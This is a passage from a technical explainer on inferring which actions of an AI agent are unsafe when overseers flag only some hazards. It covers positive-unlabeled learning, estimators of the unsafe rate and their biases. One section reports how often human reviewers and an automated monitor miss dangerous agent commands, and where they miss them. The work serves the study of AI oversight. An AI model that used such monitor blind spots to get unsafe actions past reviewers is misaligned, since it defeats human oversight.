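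The weight on a silence is based on the logarithm of Pr(silence | correct)/Pr(silence | incorrect), averaged over the trainer's probable habits. It is positive for a trainer who is usually silent about correct actions. The method needs explicit feedback at first. Once rewards and punishments have established the right action in some situations, the algorithm can learn the trainer's habits from the silences in those situations and use them to interpret silences where feedback is scarcer.

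In the user studies, a rat approached from one of 12 points around the screen and the trainer taught the dog to run toward it. In the first study, SABL, set to ignore silence, learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical score. In the second study, which 26 people completed, I-SABL succeeded about twice as often as SABL. The two learned at about the same speed until the policy was 75% correct. I-SABL was faster after that, as expected if it first needs explicit feedback to learn the trainer's habits.

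The strongest evidence for reading silence as approval comes from a simulated trainer who punished mistakes and was mostly silent about correct actions:

| How the algorithm read silence | Steps to identify the right policy | Rewards and punishments needed |
|---|---|---|
| As approval (correct) | 51 | 11 |
| Inferred from the history (I-SABL) | 76 | 15 |
| Ignored it | 191 | 37 |
| As disapproval | Failed in most runs | – |

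This result depends on a trainer who punishes most mistakes. The simulated trainer punished about 86% of them, whereas the overseer in the running example flags 60% of unsafe deletions and 10% of unsafe permission changes. Real trainers also rarely focus on punishment. The 6 punishment-focused cases among 227 came from sessions with 105 volunteers, some of them recruited from dog-training groups, where training by reward alone is common. But paid online workers, whom the researchers did not recruit that way, followed this pattern in only 4 of 519 sessions.

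I-SABL also assumes that the trainer's habits stay the same, and it has no way to represent a change in them. In the first volunteer study, eight sessions began in the punishment-focused style and only four ended in it. One trainer described rewarding good attempts at first and punishing mistakes later, once the dog had "learned", so the meaning of silence changed partway through.

The model also has a single μ₋ for all mistakes, which amounts to assuming SCAR. This limitation matters more for safety. Applied to the server agent's overseer, the model could at best learn the average flagging rate of 0.4, and the agent would then be far too confident that unflagged permission changes are safe.

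### The same action can draw a different response later

SABL and I-SABL also assume that a trainer's response doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. Each worker watched three runs and rated every step from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, the dog cut through the green squares, took a slow detour around them, or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third run, every dog took the detour, so all the workers rated the same first step.

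Workers whose dog had been crossing the green squares gave that step an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 if the dog had taken the detour all along and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. (The difference between these last two groups was not statistically significant.)

The workers rated every step, so the experiment doesn't directly measure when people leave an action unflagged. But if a negative rating corresponds to a flag, an overseer who is used to worse behavior is less likely to flag a flawed action. Suppose the server agent used to delete the only copies of files and now moves them to a folder that everyone in the company can read. The overseer might let this pass as an improvement, but flag the same action months later, when the agent normally keeps files private.

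MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of what the agent usually does there. Feedback is positive when an action is better than the agent's habit. If the agent always takes the same action in a state, Q and V are equal and the advantage is zero, however bad the action is. An overseer who followed this rule exactly would stop flagging a hazard once it became routine, and silence would mean only "no worse than usual".

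The experiment suggests that people judge a dog's behavior partly against its own past and partly against a fixed standard. Workers gave clearly negative ratings to dogs that had always taken the detour, even though the detour had an advantage of zero for those dogs.

If e drifts during training, the agent can't tell why the number of flags changed. Suppose flags on permission changes fell from 20 to 10 per 1,000. The agent might have made half as many unsafe changes, or the overseer might have become half as likely to flag them. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that either fatigue or the agent's improvement could explain this.

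### Expectations and effort

In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık turn the decision to intervene into a formula. A person who would take action a in state s steps in with probability

Pr(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q of the robot's action − k).

Here k is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Models of this form are called probit models. If k = 1 and the person's own action is worth 2 more than what they expect from the robot, they step in 84% of the time. With a gap of 1 they step in 50% of the time, and with no gap, 16%. If k rises to 3, they step in only 16% of the time at a gap of 2.

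The "expected" value comes from the person's mental model of the robot, since they have to decide whether to intervene before seeing what it does. Their silence therefore reflects the action they predicted, which may not be the one the robot took. If a robot has behaved well for an hour and then does something dangerous without warning, this model of intervention predicts that nobody will intervene in time.

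Bigger mistakes create bigger gaps in value, so the formula resembles the assumption that obvious hazards get the most flags. But this depends on the person knowing the true values, and it is an assumption of the model that they roughly do.

In most tests of MILE, simulated people intervened according to its formula, so those tests can't show whether real people follow it. The evidence about real people comes from a study in which ten participants corrected a robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole. They intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did, and better than always predicting no intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

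### Interventions follow stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) examined whether the current state and action are enough to explain interventions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the robot's actions.

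The value of the robot's action, relative to the best action available at that moment, was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. But progress over the preceding steps, measured as the change in the state's value, was lower before interventions than at other times for every participant and every task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then compared three rules for predicting interventions on data they had held back:

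| Predict an intervention when | Predictions that were right | Interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw says so, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Stalled progress was the best of the three predictors, but still a weak one. People intervened at fewer than one in five of the moments it predicted, and about 40% of their interventions came at other times. These interventions violate SAR because two identical actions in identical states can have different chances of being flagged, depending on what happened before them. Unpredictability alone would not violate SAR, since an overseer who flipped a coin over every hazard would satisfy it. To support SAR, a log must include recent history among its recorded features, and even then other unrecorded influences may remain.

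In the running example, suppose that half of the 1,000 deletions happen after the task has stalled and half while it is going smoothly, with 150 unsafe deletions in each half. The overseer flags 90% of the unsafe deletions after a stall and 30% of those made while the task is going smoothly, which keeps the average at 60%. An unflagged deletion is then unsafe 4.1% of the time after a stall (15 of 365) and 23.1% of the time when the task is going smoothly (105 of 455). An agent that ignored the task's history would estimate 14.6% in both cases.

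These interventions were more about performance than safety, because participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the instructions partly explain the link between interventions and lack of progress. An overseer who reacts to stalls would miss the many hazards that look like progress, such as deleting the only copy of a large file to free disk space. People who press an emergency stop or block fatal moves in an Atari game are at least watching for harm.

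### How often reviewers and monitors miss hazards

Studies of software agents give more direct estimates of e. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated monitor and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants handle an agent's permission requests during a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which overstepped the agent's authority. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed.

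| Overseer | What they should have caught | Cases | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 86% |
| Anthropic's monitor | The same commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic's monitor, earlier test | Real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic's monitor, earlier test | Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| People reviewing permission requests | Requests that overstepped | 238 | 40% |
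| People working with a coding agent | Hidden code defects | 71 | 61% |

The human rates vary too much to give a typical value of e, and the studies differ in too many ways to explain the variation. The form of the review may matter. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the gap suggests that they look more closely at plans. Among active command-line users, 49.5% have written rules that approve certain shell commands automatically, so those commands get no review and the user's e for them is zero.

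The testers were less likely to catch a planted command when the monitor missed it. They blocked 15% of the commands the monitor blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding a human reviewer after the monitor would therefore help less than expected from their separate detection rates.

This overlap casts doubt on the 17% miss rate. Anthropic collected the 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they exclude hazards that nobody noticed. If monitors tend to miss what people miss, the true miss rate is probably higher. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the monitor missed 81% of the hazards in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The account is secondhand and the test was designed to be hard, so it doesn't give a rate for ordinary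 use, but it shows how much the measured miss rate depends on which hazards the testers choose.

A monitor's e also depends on how its designers set it. Anthropic's monitor begins with a fast filter, which alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of whatever the filter blocks cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The multiplier (1 − e)/(1 − f) implies that a silence from the filter alone would divide the odds of "unsafe" by about 14, while a silence from the full system divides them by about 6. Updates also change e, so an engineer who pools silences from different versions is mixing evidence of different strengths. For example, after Anthropic strengthened the monitor against synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

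Human overseers can change within an hour, much as a monitor can change between versions. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The sample is small and involves code defects rather than dangerous actions, but the pattern again suggests that e depends on recent history. Success also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, and by skill, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Participants' success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks, though practice may explain part of the increase.

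Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where a hidden defect survived, so asking overseers how sure they are would not have identified the misses. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

An engineer can log how long a review took and how many requests came before it. The number of earlier requests can greatly affect how much an approval lowers the chance that an action is unsafe. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer planted commands late in a session. If a permission change has a 20% chance of being unsafe, approval by a reviewer like them lowers it to 17.2% early in the session but only to 19.2% after fifty or more requests.

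## Estimating how many unsafe actions went unflagged

When a reviewer doesn't flag an action, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by some factor. To apply that factor, the engineer needs the prior odds, which depend on the unsafe rate α. Many PU methods require the user to supply α. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes the user knows it, and Wang and colleagues, who benchmarked 17 PU algorithms in 2025, treated estimating it as outside the scope of their work.

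The number of flags gives only the product αc, so the running example's flag rate of 2% fits all of these cases:

| Unsafe rate α | Average flagging rate c | Missed hazards | Share of silent actions that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% (the truth) | 40% | 300 | 3.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 1,800 | 18.4% |

### Why recorded features are not enough

Features narrow the range without closing it. Suppose the overseer flags a random 40% of the unsafe actions of each type, so that SCAR holds and the flags fall on 120 deletions and 80 permission changes. The flags then reveal the mix of unsafe actions, which is 60% deletions and 40% permission changes. Write f for the distribution of features among all actions, f₊ for unsafe actions and f₋ for safe ones. Then

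f(x) = αf₊(x) + (1 − α)f₋(x).

The engineer can estimate f from the whole log and f₊ from the flags, but α and f₋ are both unknown. If the true α fits the log, so does any smaller value α′, combined with a different safe distribution:

f₋′(x) = [(α − α′)f₊(x) + (1 − α)f₋(x)] / (1 − α′).

*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) sets out this algebra. In the example, an engineer could claim that only 300 actions were unsafe (180 deletions and 120 permission changes) and that the overseer flagged two-thirds of them. The engineer would then be counting the other 200 unsafe actions as safe ones that happen to have the same 60/40 mix.

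The log does rule out some unsafe rates. The rate can't be below the flag rate of 2%. If the log records only the type of action, the rate also can't be above 16.7%. At that rate there would be 1,667 unsafe actions, and the 60% of them that are deletions would account for all 1,000 deletions in the log. Standard estimators choose the top of this range, which is right only if the safe actions contain no component that looks just like the unsafe ones.

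### What has to be true of the actions

Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that justify choosing the top of the range. Each is weaker than the one before:

- Separable classes: no unsafe action has the same recorded features as a safe one. The server log would need to record everything that makes an action dangerous, such as whether a deleted file had a backup and whether an account was entitled to its new permission.
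- An anchor set: under some combination of recorded values, every action is unsafe. Deletions of files with no backup could be such a set. Other unsafe actions may still look like safe ones.
- A positive function: an all-unsafe region exists, but marking it out may take any function of the features. An example is a permission change that gives access to more accounts than the project has members, which involves comparing two recorded numbers.
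- Irreducibility: the safe distribution isn't a mixture with the unsafe distribution as one of its components. No region has to be entirely unsafe, but the unsafe share must come as close to 100% as one likes. Bulk deletions would qualify if 90% were unsafe at a thousand files and 99% at ten thousand, with the share continuing to approach 100% as the number of files grew.

*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility fails when every example could belong to either class. Strictly, this holds when there are finitely many kinds of example, as in a log that records only the type of action. Irreducibility fails in the running example because 70% of deletions and 80% of permission changes are safe.

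Anchor sets are also hard to find. Even an apparently good candidate, such as sending a password file to an outside server, can include safe actions, because a security team may have asked the agent to test whether that is possible. Unless the log records the request, the test looks the same as a theft. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, write that irreducibility is generally difficult to verify and that they know of no study showing how to do it.

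All four assumptions concern the actions. To estimate α from flags, the engineer also has to assume SCAR, because otherwise the flagged actions don't represent f₊.

### Elkan and Noto's estimator

The simplest estimator comes from Elkan and Noto's 2008 paper and needs separable classes. It has four steps:

1. Hold back part of the log, including some flagged actions, and train a classifier on the rest to predict flags.
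2. Calibrate the classifier, so that the overseer really did flag about 40% of the actions to which it gives a score of 0.4.
3. Average the scores of the held-back flagged actions. This average is the estimate of c.
4. Divide the overall flag rate by it to get α.

Under SCAR, an action's score should equal c × p, where p is the probability that an action with its features is unsafe. If the classes are separable, p = 1 for every flagged action, so each one scores c and their average score is also c. With random flagging and separable features, the estimator would give c = 0.4 and α = 0.02/0.4 = 5%.

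If the log records only the type of action, the scores are 0.12 for deletions and 0.08 for permission changes. The average over the flagged actions is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.104, which gives α = 19.2%, above the maximum of 16.7% that the log allows. Averaging causes this error, because one kind of hazard that overlaps with safe actions lowers the average and so raises α, even if other kinds are perfectly distinct.

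Partial matching, another method, has the same fault. It scales the flagged distribution to match the whole distribution as closely as possible. Where safe and unsafe actions overlap, the correct scale leaves a gap that the safe actions should fill, but the method closes part of this gap by raising α. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a remedy by du Plessis and colleagues that keeps the scaled flagged distribution from exceeding the whole distribution anywhere. In the example, this would lower the estimate from 19.2% to 16.7%. The rest of the error arises because irreducibility fails, and a better matching rule can't remove it.

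### The largest share that fits

Later methods look directly for the largest α that fits, a task called mixture proportion estimation. Since the safe actions can't make a negative contribution, αf₊(x) can't exceed f(x) for any x, so

α ≤ f(x)/f₊(x) for every kind of action.

The estimate is the smallest of these ratios. Under SCAR, f₊ is the distribution of flagged actions, and by Bayes' rule the ratio for any group is the overall flag rate divided by the group's own flag rate. The estimate therefore becomes

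estimated α = (overall flag rate)/(highest flag rate in any group).

With random flagging, deletions have the highest flag rate of any action type, 12%, so the estimate of α is 0.02/0.12 = 16.7%. If the log also recorded backups and the unsafe deletions were exactly those of files without one, that group's flag rate would be 40% and the estimate would be 5%. TIcE makes this kind of estimate by using a decision tree to search for the most heavily flagged group. It looks at groups rather than single actions because a few actions would get very high scores by chance, which would make the estimate of α too low.

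Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced irreducibility in 2010, along with an estimator that converges to the true α. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that this estimator is computationally infeasible and can converge arbitrarily slowly. Scott obtained faster convergence in 2015 under stronger conditions, with the error shrinking in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. Scott's practical version estimates α from the curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false alarm rate.

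In 2016 Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari gave the first feasible algorithm with a proof of convergence. For each candidate α, it subtracts that share of the flagged distribution from the whole and measures how far the remainder is from a valid probability distribution. The distance stays near zero up to the largest share that leaves a valid distribution, then grows. The calculation scales poorly to large data sets and loses accuracy when there are many features.

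Garg and colleagues' own method, Best Bin Estimation, uses a classifier to score how much each action resembles the flagged actions. For each cutoff, it finds the share of flagged actions and the share of unlabeled actions that score higher. Dividing the unlabeled share by the flagged share gives an upper limit on α, as above. A high cutoff leaves fewer safe actions above it but also less data, so the method adds a margin for sampling error to each ratio. It then picks the cutoff with the lowest total and returns the ratio at that cutoff.

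The estimate is right if the top group contains only unsafe actions. If some safe ones get in, it tends toward

α + (1 − α) × (share of safe actions in the top group)/(share of unsafe actions in the top group).

This error can be large when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose the top group holds half of the 500 unsafe actions and 2% of the 9,500 safe ones. The estimate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02/0.5 = 8.8%, which implies 680 missed unsafe actions instead of the true 300.

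The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If the top group were pure and contained half the flagged actions, the paper's bound for 200 flags and 10,000 actions would allow an error of about 3.7 percentage points at 90% confidence. An estimate of 5% would then be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 670 missed hazards. The bound is a worst case, so typical errors should be smaller, but it guarantees very little for a log of this size.

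### How accurate the estimators are

Most published tests use data in which positives are common. Garg and colleagues, for example, set the share of positives among the unlabeled examples at 50%. On photographs of two groups of objects, Elkan and Noto's method was off by 19 percentage points and Best Bin Estimation by 9. A version that alternates between estimating α and retraining the classifier was off by 2.6 points. On film reviews, the errors were 12, 1.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. For the first two methods, the researchers used the true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier, which an engineer could not do with real data.

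Hirose and colleagues broke irreducibility on purpose by moving 20% of the positives into the negative class. They used 2,000 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled examples, with positive shares of 20%, 50% and 70%. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Simulated data | Shuttle | Wine | Dry beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan and Noto | 6.3 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (KM2) | 2.7 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
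| DEDPUL, which compares score distributions | 4.3 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Conditional independence | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are unrelated among safe actions, as file size and time of day might be. If unsafe actions tend to involve large files at night, the two features will be related in the log as a whole. Subtracting the right share of the flagged distribution removes this relationship, so the method searches for that share.

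Unlike irreducibility, this assumption can be tested without labels for the safe class. In simulations with 1,000 examples from each of two mixtures, the test detected a correlation of 0.2 in 92% of runs and raised a false alarm in 4%. But the researchers built their comparison data so that the assumption held, and the method still requires the flagged actions to be a fair sample of the unsafe ones.

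Even the smallest errors in the table are large for safety work. In a log of 10,000 actions, an error of three percentage points is 300 actions, which is as many hazards as the overseer missed. Kumar and Lambert (2023) tested smaller shares in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*. When 1% of the unlabeled examples were positive, DEDPUL's estimate was at least 2% on every data set. Their own largest-share method, PULSCAR, came closer, and it always overestimated the share in their simulations with random labeling.

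(Kumar and Lambert, like Garg and colleagues, use α for the share of positives among unlabeled examples. In the running example that is 3.1%, and the engineer has to add the 200 flagged actions back in to get 5%.)

The unsafe rate may also change after the engineer collects the flags, for instance when the company updates the agent. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates the rate in the new population directly, using labeled positives and a general sample from the old population. The method matched or outperformed competing methods, and users can calculate a bound on its error.

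### Selective flagging lowers the estimate

When irreducibility fails and SCAR holds, the largest unsafe share that fits the data is at least as large as the true α. The engineer then errs on the side of caution by expecting too many missed hazards. Selective flagging instead lowers the estimate.

Return to the overseer who flags 60% of unsafe deletions and 10% of unsafe permission changes, and suppose the log records backups. Deletions of files without a backup form an anchor set, with a flag rate of 60%. This is the highest rate in the log, so the estimators take it as the value of c, although the true average is 40%. The result is

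estimated α = 0.02/0.6 = 3.3%,

or 333 unsafe actions. Subtracting the 200 flags leaves 133 missed hazards where there are 300. The estimate for deletions is correct, at 120 missed. The whole error falls on permission changes, where the engineer would expect 13 missed hazards instead of 180.

If the most heavily flagged group is an anchor set, the estimate is αc/e, where e is that group's flagging probability. Because the estimators select the group with the highest flag rate, they tend to find the hazards that the overseer monitors best. For example, if the overseer catches every attempt to wipe a production database, that group's flag rate is 100%, the estimated α is 2%, and the engineer concludes that the overseer missed nothing. If the engineer instead hand-picked an anchor set of permission changes known to be unsafe, the flag rate would be 10% and the estimated α would be 20%.

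Elkan and Noto's average has a milder form of the same bias. If the classes are separable, it averages e over the flagged actions, and these overrepresent the hazards with a high e. The result is the mean of e² divided by the mean of e, which equals

c + (variance of e)/c.

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.06/0.4 = 0.55, which gives an estimated α of 3.6% and an estimated 164 missed hazards. The estimate is too low whenever e varies.

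Kumar and Lambert found errors in the same direction in experiments on six test sets where some kinds of positive were more likely than others to have a label. When the true share of positives among the unlabeled examples was 15% or more, all five methods that assume SCAR usually underestimated it. PULSCAR's estimates were close when the share was below 10%, but a small absolute error can still matter. For example, the anchor-set estimate above would put the unsafe share of silent actions at 1.4% instead of 3.1%, which leaves out more than half of the missed hazards.

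The proposed remedy, PULSNAR, sorts the flagged examples into clusters, estimates a separate share for each, and adds the shares. In the example, the deletion cluster would give 3%. If the log also separated unsafe permission changes from safe ones, the permission-change cluster would give 2%, for a correct total of 5%. PULSNAR was the only method with close estimates on all six test sets.

Those sets suited the method, however, because their positives fell into distinct kinds. The method assumes that every member of a cluster is equally likely to be labeled. The user also has to know beforehand whether SCAR holds. If the overseer never flags a hazard or anything like it, that hazard has no cluster, and the estimate leaves it out.

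*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pretrained model that classifies PU data without a separate value for α. Its average accuracy across 20 test sets was higher than that of four standard methods, but it too assumes SCAR, so skipping the estimate doesn't avoid the problem.

### When the two errors cancel

Overlap and selective flagging can occur together, and then the highest flag rate in the log is the largest value of e(x) × p(x). The estimate of α is correct if this maximum equals c, too high if it is smaller than c, and too low if it is larger.

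Suppose the log doesn't record whether each file had a backup, but does record whether its directory has automatic backups. Of the 1,000 deletions, 450 are in directories without them, including all 300 unsafe ones. In the other 150 cases, someone had made a copy by hand. The overseer flagged 180 of these 450 deletions, or 40%. The estimate is 0.02/0.4 = 5%, which is exactly right because two errors cancel. Only two-thirds of the group is unsafe, which lowers the flagged share, but the overseer catches unsafe deletions there at one and a half times its average rate, which raises it.

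An engineer can't tell this from the log, because the group's flag rate gives only the product of e and p. Adding more detail to the log doesn't help either, as the inferred number of missed hazards shows:

| Features in the log | If flagging is random | If flagging is selective |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 1,467 | 911 |
| Type, and whether the directory has automatic backups | 550 | 300 |
| Type, and whether the file had a backup | 300 | 133 |

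The true number is 300 throughout. Under random flagging, the estimate falls to 300 as the features improve and then stays there. Under selective flagging, it also falls with better features but continues below 300. The last figure in the selective flagging column is the only one there that is too low, yet an engineer who saw the estimate drop with each improvement to the log might reasonably take it as the most accurate.

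A high total can also be an underestimate for some types of action. The figure of 911 comes from an estimate of 1,111 unsafe actions, made up of all 1,000 deletions and 111 permission changes. That estimate is more than twice the true total of 500, but it misses nearly half of the 200 unsafe permission changes. A classifier trained with it could label too many deletions as unsafe and too few permission changes.

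The test for SCAR by Teisseyre and colleagues needs α as an input, and the usual estimators of α assume SCAR, so relying on them for the test is circular. The researchers note that estimating α under selective flagging seems to require estimating p(x) too, which needs its own assumptions. The engineer needs evidence from outside the flags to find out which column of the table applies, such as an audit of a random sample of unflagged actions.

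## Training a classifier and how its safe set becomes too large

Once the engineer has chosen a value for the unsafe rate, they can train a classifier to estimate how likely each action is to be unsafe. The agent then needs a rule for turning these probabilities into a safe set. Suppose that letting a hazard go ahead costs H and needlessly blocking a safe action costs B. If an action has probability p of being unsafe, permitting it costs pH on average and forbidding it costs (1 − p)B. The agent should therefore forbid it if

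p > B/(B + H).

If allowing a hazard is nine times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 10%. In the running example, 30% of deletions and 20% of permission changes are unsafe, so an agent that can only tell actions apart by type should forbid both types and keep only the other 8,000 actions in its safe set. With the overseer's actual flags, most training methods would also include the 1,000 permission changes.

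### Treating silence as safe

The simplest method is to train an ordinary classifier to separate flagged actions from unflagged ones. The classifier learns the flag rates, 18% for deletions and 2% for permission changes. Under SCAR, the engineer can allow for missed hazards by lowering the threshold from τ to cτ, here from 10% to 4%, as Bekker and Davis explain.

"Biased learning" methods aim for the same result during training, by penalizing the classifier more for permitting a flagged action than for forbidding an unflagged one. One early version weights flagged examples by the share of examples that are unflagged, and unflagged examples by the share that are flagged. Bekker and Davis show that this is equivalent to forbidding actions whose flag rate exceeds αc. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the correct threshold is 0.5c, so this weighting is right only when half of all actions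 are unsafe (α = 0.5).

### Picking "reliable" safe actions first

Two-step methods first label as safe only the unflagged actions that differ greatly from the flagged ones. They then train a classifier on the flagged actions and these "reliable" safe ones. Many versions repeat the second step, each time adding the unflagged actions that the latest classifier labels safe.

Bekker and Davis list 13 published combinations, which differ mainly in how they pick the reliable examples. One groups all the actions into clusters and treats the actions in any cluster without a flag as safe. Another, the spy method, hides some flagged actions, called spies, among the unflagged ones and trains a classifier to pick out the remaining flagged actions. The spies show how unsafe actions score when they have no flag, so the method labels an unflagged action safe only if it scores lower than every spy.

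Suppose the engineer hides 20 of the 200 flagged actions at random. If at least one is a permission change, it gets the same score as the unflagged permission changes, so the method doesn't label those safe. But in about 11% of draws, all 20 hidden actions are deletions. The method then labels all 980 unflagged permission changes reliably safe, including the 180 missed hazards, and every later classifier is trained on those wrong labels. If the overseer had never flagged a permission change, this would happen in every draw.

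Two-step methods assume that unsafe actions resemble the flagged ones and that safe actions look different. When the two classes are far apart, Bekker and Davis consider these methods more robust to violations of SCAR than methods that use α. When the classes are close together, they expect methods that use SCAR to work better. The second case is probably more common with missed hazards, since people tend to miss hazards that look safe.

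### The unbiased risk and how it overfits

Other methods use all the silent actions without deciding which ones are safe. They train a classifier g by minimizing the expected loss that the first section described in words:

risk(g) = α·E₊[ℓ(g,+1)] + E[ℓ(g,−1)] − α·E₊[ℓ(g,−1)].

Here ℓ(g,+1) is the loss if the action is unsafe and ℓ(g,−1) is the loss if it is safe. E is the average over the whole log, and E₊ is the average over unsafe actions, which the engineer estimates from the flagged actions. If SCAR holds and α is correct, the risk estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed classifier its average over many logs equals the true risk.

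The last two terms together represent the loss on safe actions, which can't be negative, but their estimate can fall below zero if the classifier is flexible enough to memorize the flagged actions. Suppose each action in the log has its own identifier, and a classifier forbids exactly the 200 flagged actions and permits everything else. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the first term is 0 because every flagged action is forbidden. The second is 200/10,000 = 0.02, and the third subtracts 0.05. The estimated risk is therefore −0.03, whereas a perfect classifier that forbids all 500 hazards has an estimated risk of 0. Minimizing the estimated risk would select the classifier that misses 300 hazards. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logarithmic loss, the estimate can keep falling without limit as the classifier grows more confident.

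*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a network trained to separate even digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and became negative. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but ended up doing worse. A linear model given the same task didn't have this problem.

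Their remedy, nnPU, doesn't let the estimated loss on safe actions fall below zero:

risk(g) = α·E₊[ℓ(g,+1)] + max{0, E[ℓ(g,−1)] − α·E₊[ℓ(g,−1)]}.

The algorithm trains on small batches of data. When the bracketed difference for a batch falls too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again. In the digit experiment, nnPU finished with the lowest test risk of the three methods. Its risk estimate is slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

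The limit removes the reward for memorizing but doesn't penalize it, so in the server example the memorizing classifier now scores 0, the same as the perfect one. *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, by Li, Dai and colleagues, also reports that nnPU's estimate of the loss on the negative class, here the safe actions, approaches zero.

### How far the classifier underestimates danger

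Preventing overfitting doesn't help if the flags misrepresent the hazards. The resulting error has a simple formula. Suppose the engineer assumes SCAR and an unsafe rate of α′, perhaps from one of the estimators in the previous section. The overall flag rate is αc, so the engineer infers an average flagging rate of αc/α′. The classifier learns the flag rate for each kind of action, e(x)p(x), and dividing by the inferred rate gives

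learned probability = p(x) × (α′/α) × (e(x)/c).

The second factor is the error in the unsafe rate. The third compares how often the overseer flags this kind of hazard with how often they flag hazards in general.

Minimizing the unbiased risk leads to the same formula. That method estimates E₊ from the flagged actions, in which each kind of hazard appears e(x)/c times as often as it does among all hazardous actions, and multiplies the result by α′. Treating unflagged actions as safe is also a special case, with α′ equal to the flag rate of 2%, so the factors reduce to e(x).

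| Assumed unsafe rate α′ | Deletions: learned probability | Permission changes: learned probability | Agent permits permission changes unless at least this share is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (silence means safe) | 18% | 2% | 100% |
| 3.3% (from the most heavily flagged group) | 30% | 3.3% | 60% |
| 5% (correct) | 45% | 5% | 40% |
| True probabilities | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The last column applies the 10% threshold to the formula. With the correct unsafe rate, the agent would allow permission changes even if 39% of them were unsafe, because it would calculate a probability just under 10%.

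In all three cases the safe set contains 9,000 actions instead of 8,000, and 200 of them are hazards. If the penalty is 1 for a needless block and 9 for a hazard, permitting these hazards adds a penalty of 1,800, while forbidding all permission changes would add only 800. Raising the penalty for hazards helps only if the ratio of the two penalties becomes extreme. Forbidding permission changes is worthwhile once the ratio is over 4, but an agent that learned a hazard probability of 5% would not forbid them until it was over 19, and one that learned 3.3% would not until it was over 29.

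The engineer can't fix the probabilities by raising α′, because that scales the probability for every kind of action by the same factor. An assumed rate of 20% would give the right probability for permission changes but would give deletions a probability of 180%. If the overseer never flags a kind of hazard, e(x) = 0 and the learned probability stays at zero whatever α′ is.

### Correcting for selective flagging

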